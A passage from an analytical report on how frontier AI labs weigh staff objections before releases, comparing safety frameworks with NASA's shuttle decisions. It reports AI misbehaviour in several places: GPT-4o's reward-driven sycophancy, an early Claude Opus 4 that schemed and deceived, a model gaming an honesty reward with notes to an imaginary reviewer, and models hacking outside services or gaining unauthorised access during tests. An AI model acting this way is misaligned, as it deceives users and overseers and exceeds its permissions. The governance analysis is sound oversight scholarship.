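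In-house experts write the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and the colleagues' comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models. They then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the company's directors.

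Sending the comments with the report is a good safeguard because directors can read an internal critic's own words, which Jesse Moore could not do before Challenger's launch. But the comments arrive after the decision, so they are more useful for correcting it than for preventing it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may have something close to a veto, because the company's policy includes approving relevant deployment decisions among the officer's duties. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The officer's other duties include proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it and handling reports of violations. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among those who can receive it.

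The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much in common with a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The section also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. An employee who disagrees can therefore challenge a specific claim.

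The report also describes a review before internal deployment and includes an assessment of the report's argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. A model may find mistakes that people miss, but Claude is an odd choice of independent critic because the argument is about whether such models can be trusted.

Anthropic requires more outside review than OpenAI's 2025 framework does, though with large exceptions. It must obtain a full external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism if they leave out confidential details.

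External reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. It says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

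Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). If a model's capabilities got ahead of the safeguards, the company would have to pause until the safeguards caught up.

Version 3 removed that language. Anthropic now keeps a short list of protections it will maintain whatever other companies do, and presents the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It must state in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The company can therefore conclude that the risk is high, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply with its policy.

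Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. A second reason concerns honesty within the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

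NASA's managers had a similar incentive not to call the foam strike on Columbia serious. A strict rule can make people less willing to recognise the situation it was written for. The Columbia investigators recommended moving such judgements to an independent authority, whereas Anthropic relaxed what the rule requires once the judgement is made and left the same people to make it.

Williams and Freund set out the main criticisms of the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that a leading developer considered the danger serious, and a published report is unlikely to have the same effect. Many people had understood the commitment as binding and felt misled. Other companies that had copied Anthropic's framework might now weaken theirs. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

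But the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would have paused, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise it was unlikely to keep. They also suggested easy ways to make up for the loss, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, a rule that version 3.4 does not contain.

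In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. It used that freedom seven months later, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He appears to have written this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which says that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

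The pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to, and the critics' fear that Anthropic would never do so now looks overstated. It also illustrates Amodei's distinction between being willing to stop and being required to. The policy did not require this pause and sets no test for ending it, so an employee who thought the company was resuming too early could argue that the decision was unwise, but would find it hard to argue that it broke a rule.

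### Thresholds that move

Anthropic also changed one of its thresholds as its models approached it. Under the old policy, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later version 3 removed that threshold. It kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and made the affirmative case a recommendation for the industry.

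The remaining threshold is very demanding. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The alternative test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these amount to a ninefold gain:

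$$3 \times 3 = 9$$

At double speed, one year would bring two normal years of progress, which is an 81-fold gain:

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the test is about the actual pace of progress, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. The company reasoned that the two effects might continue to cancel out. It also admitted that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

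Each of these changes has a plausible explanation, and nothing shows that Anthropic made them to clear the way for a particular model. It published the new wording and its reasons, and before version 3 it had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models. It also added a category for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. But the direction of the changes matters because the threshold also determines which models count as "highly capable", and so when external review is required. A series of reasonable steps can add up to a drift in standards, as it did at NASA, so someone outside the company could usefully compare new models with the original threshold as well as the current one.

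### When a competitor releases first

Safety frameworks often allow a lab to relax its requirements if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker protections. The justification is based on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds to what is already available. If criminals can get dangerous help from one company's model, another company may protect nobody by withholding a comparable one.

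OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

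Anthropic no longer promises most of its higher safeguards, so it no longer needs a clause for lowering them. If a decision to go ahead rests in major part on marginal risk (how much risk a model adds to what already exists), both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, which must also describe what competitors are doing. The company also says it will admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

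Competition can also make Anthropic more cautious. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its rivals with such models have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. If a rival finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a release.

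These clauses are more honest than a promise that a company would drop under pressure, and OpenAI's at least requires the company to tell the public. They also allow for the possibility that a commercial lab that stopped alone would be replaced. But every lab can use the same argument. Suppose one company releases a model that carries a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and four rivals then release similar models that each add half a percentage point. Each rival can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, but together they have doubled the risk.

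A lab that relies on marginal risk also measures its model against whatever the least careful competitor has done. Williams and Freund point out that the old escape clause gave Anthropic a reason to argue that the extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which of its scenarios applies.

A competitor's release can undo months of an objector's work. She may show that a safeguard is inadequate, only to be told that a rival's is worse. Under Anthropic's rule, people outside management at least hear that argument, while OpenAI's rule requires the company to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A framework could include both requirements.

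### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that four other large developers published in 2025 contain less information about who decides, and the companies may have replaced some of them since.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and prepares a safety case when a model reaches one. The model can't be generally released until a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version of the policy named three internal councils as examples of such bodies, but did not specify which would decide on a particular model. It also said that the company might not adopt its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

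Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model it classified as "high" risk and would stop developing one it classified as "critical". But the classification depended on whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which meant comparing it with other available tools. Meta might therefore never classify a model as "high" or "critical" risk if competitors already offered the same dangerous ability.

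Microsoft was clearer about the decision. Staff had to prepare a recommendation arguing that they had reduced the model's risk to low or medium and that its benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, then made the final decision. Because the officers can delegate the decision, a reader cannot tell how senior the person who approves a given model will be.

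xAI's framework of August 2025 was the most precise about some test results. For example, it aimed for the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology queries. On responsibility it was much looser, and said that the company intended to assign "risk owners" to particular risks. A numerical limit makes it easy to object when a model fails the test. It is no help to someone who thinks the test misses the danger, and that person needs to know who can decide to delay.

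### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The governance criteria included procedures for escalating problems, people whose job is to challenge management's decisions about risk, and a culture in which staff speak up.

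The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52% if, on each criterion, it copied whichever of the twelve frameworks did best. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by borrowing from each other, but they would still meet only about half of the standard. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

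These grades measure companies' written policies. A lab may fail to enforce its own rules, as Uber did, and a lab with a sparse policy might have a chief executive who listens to objections. A low score on escalation or challenge is still informative, because employees contesting a release can only invoke a procedure that exists. The grades predate Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's second framework, so they are a poor guide to how either company would score today.

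## How warnings fared in particular model releases

The published frameworks describe who should decide on a release, but outsiders can trace what happened to a warning in only a few actual decisions. Court testimony covers OpenAI's early disputes, and OpenAI itself explained its best-documented mistake. Anthropic has disclosed several failures in its own reports. None of these accounts is nearly as complete as the Challenger record, and they usually don't identify the person who made the final decision.

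### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky releases. Two disputes concern models that may have been released without the board's review.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India, months before the model's public launch. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in May 2026 that the test took place before the safety board had reviewed the model. She was a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the independent directors learned of the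 test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

The second dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version that OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. In Hagey's more specific account, Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, but when she checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied saying that.

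Murati is a fairly strong witness. She dealt with Altman directly, and although she now runs a rival start-up, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. The testimony of David Schizer, a governance expert, deserves less weight. Piedmont Exedra reports that he said no board could accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that the allegation was true, and Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour.

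The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but its verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati, and nobody has shown that either release did harm. The disputes matter because they were about whether a review was necessary at all, and reviewers can't consider a tester's warning about a model that never reaches them. Lawrence Mulloy similarly kept the O-ring argument from his superiors on the grounds that they didn't need to hear about that kind of problem.

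### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the main tests for catastrophic risk into a single week. Anonymous employees said they had felt pressure to meet the launch date and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to finish them but was not the best way to work. The two sides agree about the timetable but disagree about whether it weakened the tests. Outsiders could not begin to judge that until August, when OpenAI published the model's system card. The reporting doesn't establish who set the date, or whether anyone formally asked for more time.

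Nobody has linked GPT-4o to the kind of catastrophe those tests screen for. That is weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because a model with no dangerous abilities would pass whether the tests were rushed or thorough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about a new version of GPT-4o, and this time the decision-makers knew. The company launched it anyway and withdrew it within days. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

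The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT gave some that celebrated hunger.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

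Staff then put the update through the usual checks:

| Check | What staff were looking for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Skill at maths, coding and chat, and the model's personality | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small share of users | Whether people liked the new version | They seemed to |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test covered sycophancy |
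| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Whether the model behaved as intended in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update, despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI gave the trial too much weight. Thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the measures used to judge the trial, so the trial partly tested whether the model did what it had been trained to do, which was to please users. Only the expert testers asked whether the answers were good for the user, and their evidence was the hardest to quantify.

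The testers had also not identified the fault. Some were more worried about the model's changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on sessions, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern about Challenger either, but he could point to the part that would fail. The testers also had no rule to appeal to. Researchers at OpenAI were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Even the company's tests for deception and hallucination were mostly used to track progress and did not directly block a launch.

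Vague unease is a better reason to delay an update for a few days, while testers work out what is bothering them, than to cancel it. Delaying the GPT-4o update would have done little harm, since the previous version was still working. The post-mortem describes only a choice between launching the update and withholding it.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some people had been using the update for up to four days before the rollback began.

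*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, given on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts only in its longer post-mortem on 2 May. Staff offered other partial explanations in public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

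In its most important change afterward, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to doing so based on indirect measurements or "qualitative signals", even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases add a trial phase with volunteers.

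Under the new rule, testers' doubts can count even when no metric has failed, but testers still cannot veto a release. OpenAI did not say how strong a qualitative signal must be, how many testers must share it, or who decides whether it is strong enough. An executive who likes the trial results can therefore still conclude that the testers' doubts are not strong enough.

The post-mortem is good evidence that the doubts existed, because it makes the company look worse than the first explanation did. It is less useful for understanding how the decision was made, because it omits who made it, how many testers were uneasy, and whether any of them asked for a delay.

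### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic took the opposite approach to uncertainty a month later. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model crossed its capability threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models. Although it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, as a precaution. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers) and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

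Without proof that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic acted as if it was above. The precaution was fairly easy to take, because the company had spent months preparing the safeguards and could release the model on schedule.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, and said it had seen related problems itself and had largely fixed them in the released version. This is how a warning ought to work, though the evidence for the fix comes mainly from Anthropic.

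Two later disclosures make the safeguards decision look less cautious. The first is that Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's control. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but it left the company with less to prove when it declared the standard met.

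The second is that the classifiers had a large gap in coverage from the start. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's account in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even fairly unskilled attackers. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

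Anthropic later had a model search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

There is no public record of anyone warning Anthropic about the gap or overriding an objection. But for eleven months, anyone who approved a release based on those classifiers was relying on a safeguard that was missing from one route to the models. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider that route. The company has since raised its rating of the overall risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

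### Two objections to Anthropic's risk ratings

METR, the evaluation organisation, had already challenged another part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and criticised the rigour of the argument, though METR did not claim that the model was dangerous.

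METR (2026) published its reviews on 8 May, about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. Because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, it published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the changes. METR found the argument inadequate even with those changes. It could state its objection publicly in its own words, which Thiokol's engineers couldn't do before Challenger's launch, but it did so only after the model's release.

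The other objection came from inside the company. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Claude reviewed the report in 24 minutes, with access to internal documents and Slack channels. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because recent security incidents had made it less certain.

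The people who wanted the more cautious rating got it without having to prove that the models were more dangerous. But a higher rating did not by itself restrict any model, so the argument for it was easier to win than an argument about a launch. The evidence is also weak, because it consists of one remark by an AI system, which Anthropic chose to publish and which leaves unclear who argued for what.

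Claude also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the disclosures mildly reassuring on balance, provided Anthropic was not holding back the worst.

### Pauses in training

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 followed a July incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its research systems from running frontier models on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could restart. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it extended monitoring to all use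 of that model with tools.

Unlike the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run had no announced end date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company said it first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, so anyone who wants the large run to go ahead has to produce that evidence.

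OpenAI reported that these measures were very costly and delayed its research, and it estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. That makes the measures more convincing than a statement of principle. But the company has not said who ordered the pause, and it described no earlier objection that might have prevented the break-in. Uber also stopped its self-driving cars promptly after one of them killed someone, so a better test of how a lab responds to warnings is whether it pauses when an employee is worried and nothing has gone wrong yet.

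In February 2026 Anthropic staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

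The same account, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), shows that warnings can fail even when they come from software, which has no career to risk by raising them. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, which left bad tasks in training for longer. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

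### Models held back, restricted or left in service

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for the second time in four weeks. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that he wanted more safety tests and more time to review high-risk areas, because weights can't be recalled after release. OpenAI released the model that August. The delay is a rare case in which the public knows who announced the decision and why. It is also consistent with OpenAI taking more care over releases it can't reverse, since three months earlier it had launched a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts and had been able to withdraw it.

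Anthropic made a product decision not to release "Model 2," and nothing public suggests that a safety objection lay behind it. The August Risk Report describes the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's most powerful released model, and says there are no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

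SiliconANGLE covered the disclosure of Model 2 in August, and Axios reports that Anthropic's staff use the model heavily for coding and generating data. The decision to deploy it internally rested on thinner evidence than a public release would. According to thezvi, the review was much shorter and consisted mostly of discussions among key people, with test results largely from older versions of the model. Anthropic did limit the initial deployment to places with better controls.

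A lab can also restrict a model without withholding it. In 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations because of how capable it was (Anthropic, 2026). Ordinary customers got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking, while approved partners could use Claude Mythos 5, without them. People who object to a release can ask for restrictions like these instead of asking the lab to cancel it.

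Scott says in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that Anthropic decided to keep Claude Opus 4.6 in service after its safeguards had failed. The model had produced explicit sexual content, which Anthropic's rules forbid, in response to all ten direct requests. A researcher reported this through the company's bug bounty programme and got only automated replies.

This is weak evidence of a decision, because the automated replies suggest that the complaint may never have reached anyone who could withdraw the model. The incident is also separate from the safeguard failures described in the August Risk Report, which concerns catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. If Scott's account is right, the reporting channel did not produce an answer, which is a different problem from an executive rejecting a warning.

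### Why harmless overrides stay hidden

Outsiders learned about most of these decisions because something went wrong or because the company wanted to announce them:

| Decision | Who raised a concern beforehand | Who decided | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nobody, as far as is known | Unclear | An employee told a director; later reporting and testimony |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati questioned the claim that it needed no review | Disputed | Altman's firing and Musk's lawsuit |
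| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Safety staff felt rushed | Unclear | Employees spoke to reporters |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | Not named | Users complained, and OpenAI explained |
| Claude Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | Apollo Research, about an early version | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | Anthropic announced it |
| Open-weight model delay, July 2025 | Nobody, as far as is known | Altman announced it | Altman announced it |
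| OpenAI training pause, 2026 | Nobody, as far as is known | Not named | OpenAI announced it after the break-in |

If an executive overrides a tester and the launch goes well, nobody has much reason to mention it, because doing so would make the company look careless and the tester look wrong. This makes it impossible to work out from public cases how often labs listen to warnings.

Suppose testers at a lab object to ten launches in a year. The lab delays two of them and overrides the objections to the other eight, and one of those eight launches goes visibly wrong. The lab has heeded one objection in five, and seven of its eight overrides did no visible harm. But if the lab announces both delays and users expose the failure, outsiders see only those three cases. They might conclude that the lab heeds two objections in three and that overriding one is always a mistake.

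The same gap makes it hard to judge the April 2025 decision fairly. OpenAI said the decision was wrong after seeing the result. Whether "slightly off" should have been enough to stop the launch depends on how often testers say that about updates that turn out fine, and the post-mortem gives no figure. If they say it about half of all updates, always waiting would delay many launches, but if they had hardly ever said it before, OpenAI ignored a strong signal. A lab could measure this by logging every objection before launch and later publishing the totals, including false alarms.

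A release can also look harmless only because nobody has found the harm. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February but did not discover the incident until August, so whoever approved the release did not know about it, although the company's transcripts contained the evidence. Anthropic also missed the incident in its first search of about 141,000 test runs.

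After Anthropic disclosed the first three such incidents, US Representative Greg Casar asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it beforehand. In a follow-up letter, his office listed this among the questions Anthropic had failed to answer fully.

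## Internal channels for objection at AI labs

An employee who thinks a release is a mistake normally starts by telling the people working on it. If they go ahead anyway, she needs a way to raise her objection with someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies that offer one, but these policies work better for reporting that a colleague broke a rule than for objecting that a permitted release is unwise.

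### Reporting a violation at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy covers suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic gave staff an expanded version of the reporting policy in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. An employee who isn't sure whether something violates the scaling policy can ask informally, without filing a report. Anthropic added this option in 2026.
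2. If she thinks there has been a violation, she can report it, anonymously if she prefers. The 2026 update also added reporting channels.
3. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If it concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among those who can receive it.
4. Anthropic investigates. Under the 2025 version of the scaling policy, it also had to correct any violation it confirmed, and the officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

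Anthropic forbids retaliation against people who use the procedure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, reviewed an earlier version of the policy. It found that Anthropic used NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool, for anonymous reports. It also found that Anthropic had written the policy for employees and board members, though research partners and outside evaluators seemed able to use it too.

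The main exception is scope, since Anthropic states that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. The company handles other misconduct and legal violations under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote its review.

The informal inquiry is useful. Anthropic issued four versions of its scaling policy between February and May 2026, so an employee could easily be unsure what the current rules require. Asking a question is also easier than making an accusation, especially about a colleague.

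The officer's dual role is a weakness, because the same person approves Risk Reports with the chief executive and receives complaints that someone broke the policy. An employee who thinks an approval violated the policy is therefore often complaining about a decision the officer made. The employee can take that complaint to a board member, but only if they realise that it counts as a complaint about the officer's conduct.

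### Two tracks at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns".

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaking a law or company policy, including deliberate violations of AI safety policies | A good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm, for example because of weak safeguards or gaps in the launch process |
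| Where to take it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| What OpenAI does | An investigator without a conflict of interest gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Deadlines | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days | None specified |
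| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee, if the allegation is serious | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI says that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Compliance can escalate the issue, or close the review if it concludes that the appropriate people have already made the decision.

The boundary between the tracks is blurred. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but classes an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. Someone who notices that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did it on purpose. Yet intent affects whether an investigator looks into it and whether the person who reported it can expect an update within a month.

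OpenAI says it cannot identify someone from the technical data behind an anonymous report. Compliance can still send the person questions through the Integrity Line, which makes anonymous reports easier to follow up than an unsigned note. But anonymity is harder to keep in a technical dispute. If three people ran a test and one has been complaining about the result for a week, her colleagues will probably guess who reported it.

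Written protections against retaliation are fairly broad. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes attempts to dismiss or demote an employee, cuts to her responsibilities, and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating her. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so people could disagree about whether a poor review that follows an objection is retaliation. An employee is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she reasonably believes the issue deserves more attention, but not if she knows her claim is false or misleading.

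Staff can also report to a government body without telling OpenAI first.

### When nobody has broken a rule

In the earlier hypothetical, a tester found that a model refused only 60 of 100 harmful requests in one language. If the executive launched it anyway, the difference between a violation and a bad decision would matter a great deal to the tester.

At Anthropic, she could report that decision through the noncompliance procedure only if it broke the scaling policy. The company would violate the policy if it used competitors' behaviour to justify releasing a model without the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not if it went ahead despite an acknowledged risk because the benefits seemed to justify it. Her objection might still reach the board if she were one of the colleagues whose comments accompany the Risk Report.

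At OpenAI, her objection would qualify as a safety concern. She could point out that the advisory body had seen only the phrase "some residual multilingual weakness", without the figure of 60. That is a strong complaint under OpenAI's test because the body lacked important information. If it had seen the figure and still recommended the launch, Compliance could properly close her case. Neither company promises to delay the launch while it considers her objection.

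OpenAI's procedure is therefore designed to correct decisions made without the facts. It would have suited the Challenger dispute, in which the officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers opposed it. But it would have added nothing in 2006, when NASA's Administrator heard two senior officials' objections to a shuttle launch and overruled them.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this limit. A company can't reopen every decision that someone dislikes. OpenAI asks employees who disagree to consider whether the decision was made in good faith, with sound reasoning and real debate, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, but objectors often dispute whether the reasoning was sound. Under NASA's formal dissent procedure, management has to explain its decision to objectors, and they can appeal. OpenAI promises to tell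 objectors when its review is over, and warns that it may not resolve every concern to their satisfaction.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In 2024, OpenAI's terms for departing employees became a scandal. Employees who left could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they criticised the company. According to Longterm Wiki, that equity could be worth millions of dollars. The terms also affected current employees, because anyone who might resign over a safety dispute knew they could lose their equity by speaking publicly.

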